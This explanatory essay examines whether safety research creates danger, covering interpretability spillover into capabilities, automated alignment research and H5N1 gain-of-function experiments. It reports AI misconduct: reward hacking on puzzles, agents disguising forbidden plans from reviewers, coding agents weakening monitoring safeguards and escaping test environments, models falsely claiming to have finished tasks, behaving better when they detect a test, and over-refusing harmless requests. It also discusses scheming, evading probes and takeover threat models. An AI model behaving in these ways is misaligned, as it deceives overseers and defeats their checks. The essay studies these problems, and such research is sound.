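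The H3 results allow a rough estimate of how much interpretability contributed, because they can be compared with those of Gated State Spaces, a model that nobody designed around the recall tasks. Without attention, Gated State Spaces had a perplexity of 24.0 and H3 had 21.0, which closed most of the gap to the Transformer's 20.6. But a Gated State Spaces hybrid with two attention layers scored 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid's 19.6. Fu and colleagues scaled up the H3 hybrid, and H3's special design accounts for only about 0.2 of that hybrid's 1.0-point lead over the Transformer.

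Even that share isn't wholly due to interpretability. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper, published long before anyone described induction heads. They took the multiplication steps from earlier work on more efficient attention, and wrote a separate algorithm to make state space models run faster on modern chips. The recall tasks are also an imperfect guide to language ability, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both but predicted real text better.

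Poli and colleagues found that a set of designs ranked in the same order on their small tasks as on real text. If that holds generally, interpretability has given designers a way to screen ideas with little compute, and this could be worth more than either architecture.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, quotes the Hyena team as saying that their work "would not have been possible" without, among other things, research on the mechanisms of Transformers. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, and this one doesn't show that the team would have failed without that research. The post said that the two papers would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, but that they made the worry about spillover concrete.

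### Attention sinks

Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights must add up to one. When nothing earlier in the text is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and it often goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed that this has practical consequences. A model processing a very long text has to drop old tokens to save memory, and its output deteriorated badly once it dropped the first few. Keeping those few let it continue for millions of tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, include a related feature that lets the model attend to no tokens.

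Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the sustained study of attention, including attention sinks, with "numerous fundamental improvements". Potts also mentions better ways of encoding each token's position in a Transformer's input, which helped make very long prompts possible. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image networks to find a record-setting classifier.

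Potts accepts that much of this analysis was informal and relied on intuition, but counts it as interpretability. On that broad definition, interpretability has clearly made AI more capable. The work on attention sinks is in one respect better evidence of this than H3, because its findings influenced models that a leading company released. It is weaker evidence about safety research, since Xiao's group was trying to make models handle long texts efficiently. The work on induction heads came from a company that studies interpretability largely for safety, so H3 is the closer example of a spillover from safety research.

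### Training on a model's internal signals

Some researchers now use interpretability to decide what a model learns. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from early 2026, Goodfire objects that developers train a model, test it, adjust the training and start again, with no way to steer in between. In the essay's example, ordinary training on text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate teaches both the arithmetic and the pirate talk. Goodfire wants to split each training update into parts with readable labels, then keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate talk.

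The essay presents this mainly as a way to give AI human values. It also promises models that learn more from fewer examples, and "a dramatically better return to scale" on computing power. Goodfire is deliberately seeking these capability gains. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire announced the programme alongside a $150 million fundraising round that valued the company at $1.25 billion.

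The company's first large experiment tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Probes picked out doubtful claims in the model's answers, and the model had to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections by reading the activations of an unchanged copy of the model, and those scores became the reward in training.

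The full system cut hallucinations by 58%, but training the model accounted for only 10 of those percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which seemed to make it more careful afterwards. The remaining 13 came from fixing the claims themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model cut hallucinations by roughly 31%.

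The trained model was no more capable on standard tests. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 26.3 to 27.3. Any gain in AI capability is more likely to come from the training method. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimated that using a strong model with web search as the judge would have cost about $344,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good attempts, has worked best in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. A cheap reward for work that is hard to check would help developers train many other skills, including ones unrelated to safety.

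A later experiment addressed reward hacking, where a model collects its reward without doing the task properly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, with a prompt telling it not to open a file that contained the target number. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

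Fel and colleagues then scored each attempt by how strongly the activations pointed in a direction associated with cheating, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. With this penalty, cheating almost stopped, and the share of honest solutions reached 96–98%. The benefit extended to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, although the models had not trained on chess. The original model solved 26% of those puzzles honestly, the model trained without the penalty solved 1%, and the models trained with it solved 48–71%.

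The size of these gains is weak evidence about normal training, because the experimenters made cheating unusually easy. But reward hacking also wastes effort in real training runs. A developer who prevents it gets a model that is more honest and better at its tasks, so in this case the safety benefit and the capability gain are hard to separate.

### Can the same tools still check a model?

If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, they may not know whether the deception is gone or the probe now misses it. Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as a final test before release, and training on the same signals could make that test unreliable. Goodfire concedes that this is "a real tension".

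Fel and colleagues measured how training affected the probe's accuracy in the puzzle experiment. In one version, training could directly adjust the activations that the probe read. The probe's accuracy on known examples fell from 98% to 57%, close to chance, even though the model had stopped cheating. In the other versions, where the probe's score affected only the reward, accuracy was still 87–90%. A new probe fitted to the trained model was right 97–98% of the time in every version, so the activations still contained the information.

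The results were similar when Fel and colleagues trained models to avoid harmful answers. After 400 updates that ran directly through the probe, the original probe tended to rate harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, but a new probe again recovered most of the signal. In an image classifier, one method of erasing a concept hid it from simple probes, but a more complex probe could still detect it. The network had stored the concept in another form, and its later layers converted it back to its original, simpler form.

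Some monitors can still work after a model is trained on internal signals, provided that developers choose the method carefully and refit their probes. The tests that showed this relied on examples that people had already labelled. In the puzzle experiment, those examples came from the original model, so the results don't show whether a new probe would detect a kind of cheating that appeared only in the trained model. Prasad and colleagues say that their probes still worked after training, but that more intense training might change this.

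Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, but tests before release can use slower, more thorough ones, including AI agents that investigate a model's internals. Goodfire admits that such schemes are still hypothetical, and that tools built on the same assumptions about how models store concepts could fail together. Some critics defend the train-and-test cycle that Goodfire wants to replace. If developers never train on a model's internals, they have less reason to fear that those internals look good without being good.

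The risk seems acceptable for hallucinations, because people can check a model's claims by other means. It is more serious for deliberate deception, where the model's behaviour may show no sign of it and an independent check of the model's internals would be most valuable. Neither group's experiments tested this case.

### The safety benefits so far

In August 2025 Potts still had no example of interpretability succeeding at improving safety. In the obvious recent case, ChatGPT's flattery problem, people noticed the fault from the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as was publicly known, interpretability played no part.

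Interpretability has since become more useful for safety. In September 2025 Anthropic used it in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it behaved worse in some cases. This showed that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

Fel and colleagues have come close to providing the example Potts wanted. One training stage of OLMo 3, a family of open models, makes the models much more likely to abandon an answer when a user objects. An AI judge found signs of flattery in less than 1% of the training examples, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs of answers barely helped. Fel and colleagues instead penalised the model for relying on an internal direction linked to sycophancy, which prevented the increase and kept most of what the stage was supposed to teach. The method worked on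 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Their work on harmful requests had worse side effects. Average harmfulness on one standard test fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, where lower is safer. But the models also refused 14–20% of harmless requests, up from about 2%, and much longer training produced long moralising answers or repeated refusals.

These results are useful, and the sycophancy result is impressive because the obvious remedy, cleaning the data, had failed. But they are still far from interpretability's goal of detecting deception in powerful models.

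### Two readings of the record

On one reading, interpretability research has added almost nothing to AI capabilities. A commenter on the H3 forum post wrote that earlier teams had also credited interpretability for their advances, but that none of those advances had lasted as models grew. The commenter cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power usually beat clever designs based on human insight. The later success of hybrid models counts against this view, but less than it might seem, because little of the H3 hybrid's advantage came from interpretability.

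The spillover to capabilities may have been small only because interpretability hasn't yet succeeded. One commenter pointed out that the field had improved alignment as rarely as it had improved capabilities. This commenter expected general discoveries to help capabilities more, because alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it, and therefore wanted researchers to concentrate on how models represent values.

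A reply in the same discussion questioned that inference. If developers already have many ways to make AI stronger, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach could matter enormously for alignment. A third participant thought that interpretability was still far from dangerous and that drawing capabilities researchers into it would do good. (Whether to publish the findings is a separate decision.)

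Interpretability tools were weak up to 2023, so the record to that point can't show whether spillover into capability is naturally low or whether weak tools limited it. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from tools that work. Developers could train pairs of models with the same computing budget, using internal signals for only one of each pair, and compare them on skills that the signals didn't target. As the tools improve, the difference should stay near zero if spillover is naturally low, and grow if weak tools have been limiting it. Benchmarks that separate safety from capability would make the comparison easier. Companies could also check which improvements in their released models began with an interpretability finding, and whether another team was already close to the same idea.

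The hallucination experiment slightly favours the first reading, because Prasad and colleagues trained on internal signals and general ability barely changed. The puzzle experiment favours the second, because the method that stopped the cheating also produced much better solvers. The second reading seems more likely to be right about the future. Once probes were accurate enough to supply rewards, researchers soon used them to train models, and at least one well-funded company expects this to make training more efficient. A lack of big successes so far would not be very reassuring. As the first commenter noted, few capability advances keep working as models grow, so each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

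## Does automating alignment research require AI that is already dangerous?

In automated alignment research, the risky intermediate product is the AI that does the work, whereas interpretability findings add to the danger only if somebody uses them to build a stronger model. Models that companies already sell can fix some known alignment failures, so part of the agenda doesn't require more dangerous AI. Judging whether a more powerful system is safe is harder, and an AI good enough to do that might also be able to escape human control.

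### Building the researcher first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. On the "humans-only path", people work out how to build one by themselves. On the other, they first build an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, then use its help with the rest. Carlsmith calls such an AI an "alignment MVP". MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a business term that the alignment researcher Jan Leike applied to alignment in 2022.

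According to Carlsmith, building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research better than any human, so anyone who knew how to build one would also know how to build an alignment MVP. The reverse may not hold, because people might be able to build a safe human-level researcher but need its help to build an aligned superintelligence. Carlsmith also expects the MVP to speed up the remaining work and to be much easier to build in practice, though the latter is, he admits, open to dispute. AI companies already expect capabilities to develop this way, with AI gradually taking over the work of building superintelligence from human engineers.

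This argument concerns difficulty and doesn't settle whether the AI would be dangerous. An AI that matched the best alignment researchers would probably be an excellent capabilities researcher too, and its owner could run many copies. Much also depends on the word "safely" in the definition. Developers could just as easily mistake an AI with the same skills and bad motives for a breakthrough, and nothing in the argument shows that they would get the safe version first.

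An alignment MVP can work under human supervision. Carlsmith distinguishes building one from reaching "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer do anything useful to keep the research safe or correct. Before hand-off, people could read the AI's work as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem.

If both routes fail, Carlsmith says, people could refuse to build superintelligence, or they could try to enhance human researchers, for example through whole brain emulation, since emulated humans might have human values by default. Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement but worries that it would require too much capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more powerful AI.

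### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI helps developers build better AI. In the safety loop, safe access to capable AI helps people learn to handle even more capable AI. In the scariest scenarios, the capabilities loop runs at the speed of AI labour while the safety loop is limited by slow, scarce human labour. Humans then run out of time unless alignment turns out to need little work or developers hold back.

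In the preceding essay of the same series, Carlsmith called the stage when the safety loop could do the most good the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". At this stage, AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but, given the precautions people have taken, not yet capable of disempowering humanity. Carlsmith wasn't sure that there would be such a stage, or that it would last long.

The sweet spot exists only if AI becomes able to do alignment research before it becomes able to take over. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top humans, and notes that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If Carlsmith is right, the research ability can't arrive later than the ability to take over. But the two could arrive together, leaving no sweet spot, so anyone relying on it needs a separate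 reason to think that the research ability comes first.

Taking over requires more than research skill. A rogue AI would have to get computers and money and survive determined opposition. Better security makes all of that harder without making research harder, so precautions can lengthen the sweet spot. Careless developers can also shorten it. A reader commenting on the earlier essay pointed out that the most capable AI a company could use safely if it did everything right may be far beyond what a real company, with ordinary coordination problems, would manage to use safely. The same reader said that measuring capability on a single scale was an oversimplification, and Carlsmith agreed that the scale left this out. An AI could be superhuman at breaking into computers and mediocre at judging an argument about alignment, in which case the danger would come before the benefit.

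There is some evidence that AI has reached the lower part of the range in which it can help with alignment research without being dangerous. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 was low. However, it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Around the same time, Claude models were doing alignment research that compared well with experienced people's ideas.

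The precautions that would let developers safely use more capable AI are also showing signs of strain. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments. None of this came close to a takeover. But coding agents are the systems that would do automated alignment research, and an agent that weakens its developer's monitoring narrows the range of capability at which AI can do that research safely.

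### Which research speeds up first?

The main objection to relying on the sweet spot is that AI will automate capabilities research first, because people can check it more easily. Carlsmith's own classification of research explains why. A lot of capabilities research is "number-go-up" research, where success means improving a definite measurement, such as a benchmark score. Alignment research is partly "normal science", where people ask whether an experiment was interesting or a hypothesis fits the data, and partly "conceptual research", where they can only think hard about whether an argument is right. Philosophy relies on the same kind of judgment, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement there. Alignment is also a young field, with few finished examples to train an AI on and few experts to grade its attempts.

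Carlsmith replies that capabilities research also includes normal science, so the difficulty of checking will slow it down too. Companies have strong commercial reasons to overcome this difficulty, because it also hinders automating much other valuable work. Carlsmith also thinks that AIs that could do only the experimental part of alignment research would still help greatly with the conceptual part, since they could run huge numbers of tests on methods for checking AI work. But Carlsmith accepts that this help could come too late. If AI can improve AI before it can do science in general, developers may have used up much of the available time before alignment research speeds up.

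Capabilities work is speeding up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how the company's coding agents contribute to its research. In October, agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, EconoTimes reports. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could come from their getting better at choosing suitable tasks.

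Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. That code is fairly easy to test, so being easy to check doesn't guarantee early automation, and the order in which tasks are automated may be less tidy than the objection assumes.

Agents have also begun to contribute ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI staff complained of "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgement. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from humans, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

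Claude led 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The ratings behind these figures come partly from Claude, so they are less reliable than an outside count.

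METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this help sped up development. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimated speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

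A simple calculation shows why these figures matter for alignment. Suppose the sweet spot would have lasted two years at the old pace of development. If capabilities now advance 1.9 times as fast, it lasts a little over one year, and alignment researchers have to work 1.9 times as fast merely to get through what they would have done anyway. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the sweet spot lasts about 17 months and they have to work 1.4 times as fast. So AI assistance gives alignment a net gain only if it speeds up alignment more than it speeds up capabilities. (This treats progress on benchmarks as progress towards the ability to take over, which is crude.)

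Neither company has published that comparison. In *Research acceleration the view inside OpenAI*, which discusses the company's earlier figures, a new OpenAI employee hoped that AI companies and safety organisations would release enough data to show which kind of research is gaining more. OpenAI does report that staff contributions to safety and alignment, counted in working weeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracks. But it attributes this partly to new hires and to staff who moved into safety work, so the figure reflects where people directed their effort rather than how much AI helped them.

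### Ten alignment failures

The best direct evidence that AI can help with alignment comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known failures. These included deception, power seeking and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request. They also included flattery, hallucination and reward hacking, which interpretability researchers have tried to fix too.

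For each failure, other Claude agents first surveyed the research. Five Opus agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. After a separate copy of Claude approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, shared the score with the other four agents, and started again. The rules forbade agents to copy a stronger model's behaviour or to train on benchmark questions.

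Every failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of another gives 40% rather than 50%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

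The agents made progress on all ten failures. In each case, their top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held under Petri, an automated auditing tool that generates conversations to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not generalise this way.

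Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, excluding graphics processors, while a researcher who used the full eight hours would cost $1,200.

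Human guidance didn't seem to help either. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well.

### What the agents had in their favour

The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as direct. The humans submitted an idea and never learned how it scored, so they couldn't improve it. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and the reported result is the best of these, so it almost certainly reflects some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, so the agents had very little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and better resources, might have had stronger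 ideas.

The models being fixed were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In longer runs, the agents reduced all ten failures at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. Another test was closer to what the agenda needs, which is for one generation of AI to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on Petri's alignment measure, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet's training set had only about 2,400 examples, but the early version had already had some training related to alignment.

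The models may have become safer partly by becoming less useful. The check on general ability could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The small models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but probably not a drop in all ten cases.

The agents also cheated occasionally. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had tested the same model again, hoping to get a better score by luck, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method. That is reassuring about this experiment, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might have interfered with the scoring.

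A more basic limitation is that people had already noticed each failure, agreed that it was bad and built a test to score it. The failures of a future superhuman model may have no tests, and some may appear only after days of independent work. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Their results show that released models can do useful alignment research when the goal is to improve a measured score, but provide much less evidence about conceptual research.

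### How honest agents could produce a false safety case

The danger in automating conceptual alignment research doesn't depend on the AI having bad intentions. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that agents could persuade their developers that a misaligned AI was safe even if the agents weren't scheming, meaning secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

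One proposal is a chain in which each AI helps show that the next, more capable one can be trusted. At each step, people and AI combine the research into an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developers deploy the model, which then helps assess its own successor. One badly mistaken estimate would put a misaligned AI in charge of the next estimate.

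Such an estimate depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear test of success. Some are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard because people make systematic errors when judging them. For example, researchers can't safely give a superhuman AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to study weaker models or artificial situations and judge what the results imply about the real case.

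Human scientists get such judgements wrong too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity led them to abandon the idea. They could correct their mistake because they could keep testing. Alignment researchers might discover a mistake by deploying a misaligned AI, and then they may not get a second attempt.

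Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make the problem worse. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test to the model being tested. Eventually the arguments may rest on concepts that people can't follow.

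Agents also produce far more work than people can read. Anthropic's monitoring system shows the scale of the problem, though it looks for bad behaviour rather than bad research. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human reviewer.

Models already misreport their work under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they may not be able to when the task has no right answer to compare with.

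Correct research can still lead to a false conclusion if developers combine it badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, but which all rely on the same theory of how AI behaves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and that a trustworthy model always passes a test while a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong a scheming model passes every test. The chance that the model is scheming then falls only to about 9%, and a hundred more tests based on the same theory would barely lower it.

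Copies of an AI have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. In the August experiment, for example, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating and carried out the Petri audits. The benchmarks supplied some independent evidence, but every other check could have missed a problem that all Claude models overlook.

Bowkis and colleagues argue from examples and general principles but don't measure how much worse AI research would be than human research. Human alignment researchers also share theories, and often training and friends. An AI with unfamiliar blind spots could even be a useful reviewer, because it might notice errors that people overlook. The argument is most convincing for a programme in which one family of models does nearly everything, which is also the cheapest way to run one.

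### Checking work that people can't judge

Training agents directly on human ratings wouldn't solve the problem, since the ratings are what go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two main alternatives.

Developers could train an agent on tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to similar tasks that people can't. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. To find out whether the skill had carried over, developers would have to judge the agent's work on the harder tasks, which they already couldn't do. Otherwise, they would need a theory of how models generalise that was reliable enough to use without checking.

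The other alternative, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people supervise work too hard for them alone. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim until the disagreement narrows to a small point that a human can settle. This works best when a conclusion follows step by step from smaller claims. But a safety assessment consists of many uncertain judgements that depend on each other, and existing methods have no good way to recombine them. Experts may also disagree on some of the small points. Carlsmith has doubts about how far such methods can go, and finds it hard to see how they could let average online gig workers assess new research in string theory.

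Both alternatives get harder if the AI might be scheming. Carlsmith points out that the AI could sabotage its research or pretend to be less able than it is. Developers would then have to prevent scheming, detect it, or get good research out of an AI that was working against them, the last of which Carlsmith calls "quite scary".

Researchers can begin testing these methods with existing models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, and measuring how much each method helps the non-experts. Researchers could also give an agent the notes from a finished project it had never seen, ask it to continue the work, and compare its results with what people found. One team could plant errors in a collection of papers for another team to find with AI assistance. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into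 a few new, highly informative studies, which would leave people with less to read and fewer hidden connections to miss.

If such methods work, developers could trust AI with more of the conceptual work before it becomes able to take over. If they fail, developers will at least know that a persuasive safety assessment isn't enough. This research needs only existing models and questions with known answers, so while AI can help but can't yet take over, it seems a better use of time than producing more evidence of the same type.

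### Using strong models and hastening their arrival

The August experiment used models that Anthropic had built for other reasons, so it created no new dangerous model. Its findings and tools could still help capabilities research. In tests on flattery, the agents' score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when they couldn't read each other's results, and from 29.4% to 20.7% when they had no survey of earlier research. These results come from single runs and are only suggestive, but they would interest anyone designing a team of AI research agents. A developer could also replace the safety benchmarks with capability benchmarks and keep the rest of the system. AI companies already have agents doing capabilities research, so the extra help is probably small.

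Training a stronger model sooner to do alignment research with it is much harder to defend. Suppose a company brings its next model forward by six months for this purpose, and all later models, including its competitors', also arrive six months early. Everyone who works on alignment then has six months less before AI becomes able to take over. The new model has to make up for that lost time before it produces any net benefit, and it would have to do so mainly in conceptual work, because existing models can already handle many of the problems whose solutions can be scored.

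In practice a company's motives are mixed, since it may say that it needs the strongest models for safety while also wanting to sell them. If it would train the next model on the same date even if alignment researchers had no use for it, the researchers are using a model that was coming anyway. But if the promise of automated alignment research persuades investors, staff or governments to accept a faster schedule, the agenda is responsible for part of the danger. Carlsmith lists misuse of the idea, complacency and distraction from capability restraint among the practical concerns about using AI for safety.

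Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research doesn't require anyone to go faster. Carlsmith treats restraint as extremely important, and the earlier essay suggested that efforts at restraint could concentrate on the sweet spot. A developer could stop there and move its AI labour from capabilities to alignment, whether or not it releases the model. Some people inside the companies already want to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions a similar call from the company's chief executive for coordination on pace.

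Outsiders would need to be able to tell whether a company had made the switch. Anthropic now publishes how it divides its computing power between AI development and safety research, but it cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. A small share of computing power could therefore support a large safety effort. A better sign would be less AI labour going into building the next model and more going into alignment.

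## Should safety researchers create the danger they want to prevent?

Researchers in brain emulation, interpretability and automated alignment would prefer to avoid producing anything dangerous along the way. Other researchers create a danger deliberately so they can study it before it arises on its own. AI safety researchers do this when they train models to misbehave. Virologists have debated the practice for longer, and some have tried to estimate how many people it could kill.

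### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that first infected people in 1997. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) reports about 600 human cases up to early 2013. More than half of those infected were thought to have died, though some experts consider that rate exaggerated. The virus rarely spread between people, and virologists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily among mammals.

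In 2011, two groups announced that they had altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Fouchier told *Science* that the result was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Both papers came out in 2012, after a US government advisory board reviewed them. Scientists call this "gain-of-function" research because the microbe gains an ability. Most gain-of-function work, such as designing viruses to attack tumours, carries no risk of a pandemic.

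The experiments were meant to settle whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. They would also give surveillance teams a list of genetic changes to look for in wild viruses and help vaccine makers decide which strains to prepare for.

The best-documented use of gain-of-function data came in Cambodia, where 26 people caught H5N1 in 2013, compared with 11 between 2005 and 2012. Some of the viruses carried changes that the ferret experiments had linked to easier spread. *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, 2014) reports that World Health Organization (WHO) experts responded by preparing a candidate vaccine virus, a safe seed strain from which manufacturers can start production, and that without gain-of-function data nobody would have had a reason to pick that strain. But the rise in cases and the poor match with older candidates had already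 led the experts to propose a vaccine against that branch of the H5N1 family. So the experiments affected which strain the experts chose and how urgently they treated it, but probably not whether they acted.

Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, report an estimate that the quick response to the virus in Cambodia brought a possible vaccine forward by at least a month. A matched vaccine still takes three to six months to roll out, which they consider too slow to affect the peak of an epidemic. Nobody can show that the response prevented a pandemic. Investigators later found that the virus hadn't passed between people in Cambodia, and that the worrying changes had appeared in patients after infection, not in poultry.

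Critics also doubt that the list of changes works as a warning system. A mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes, and when researchers put the same changes into a more recent H5N1 strain, that strain didn't become transmissible in the same way. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that the exact mutations matter less than what they do to the virus. The two groups found different mutations in the same viral protein, so researchers now check that protein first when a new H5N1 virus appears.

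Defenders of gain-of-function research mostly cite the discovery that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Critics answer that sensible governments were already planning for an H5N1 pandemic. The argument revived when the virus reached American dairy cattle in 2024. By May 2026 it had affected more than 1,100 herds, according to *Infection and transmission dynamics of bovine and human influenza A H5N1 viruses*. The United States had by then recorded 71 human cases, one of them fatal, since the current strain arrived. In the Los Angeles Times' *Why scientists say we are fighting H5N1 bird flu with one hand* (2024), Richard Webby, who directs a WHO flu centre, said that wider acceptance of gain-of-function research would have helped scientists understand the virus better. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied that officials mainly needed to know which animals and people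 had the virus and how ill they became, and that gain-of-function experiments could not have told them this.

The experiments' known benefit is modest. They helped experts set priorities, but there is no good evidence yet that those priorities saved lives.

### Deaths per laboratory-year

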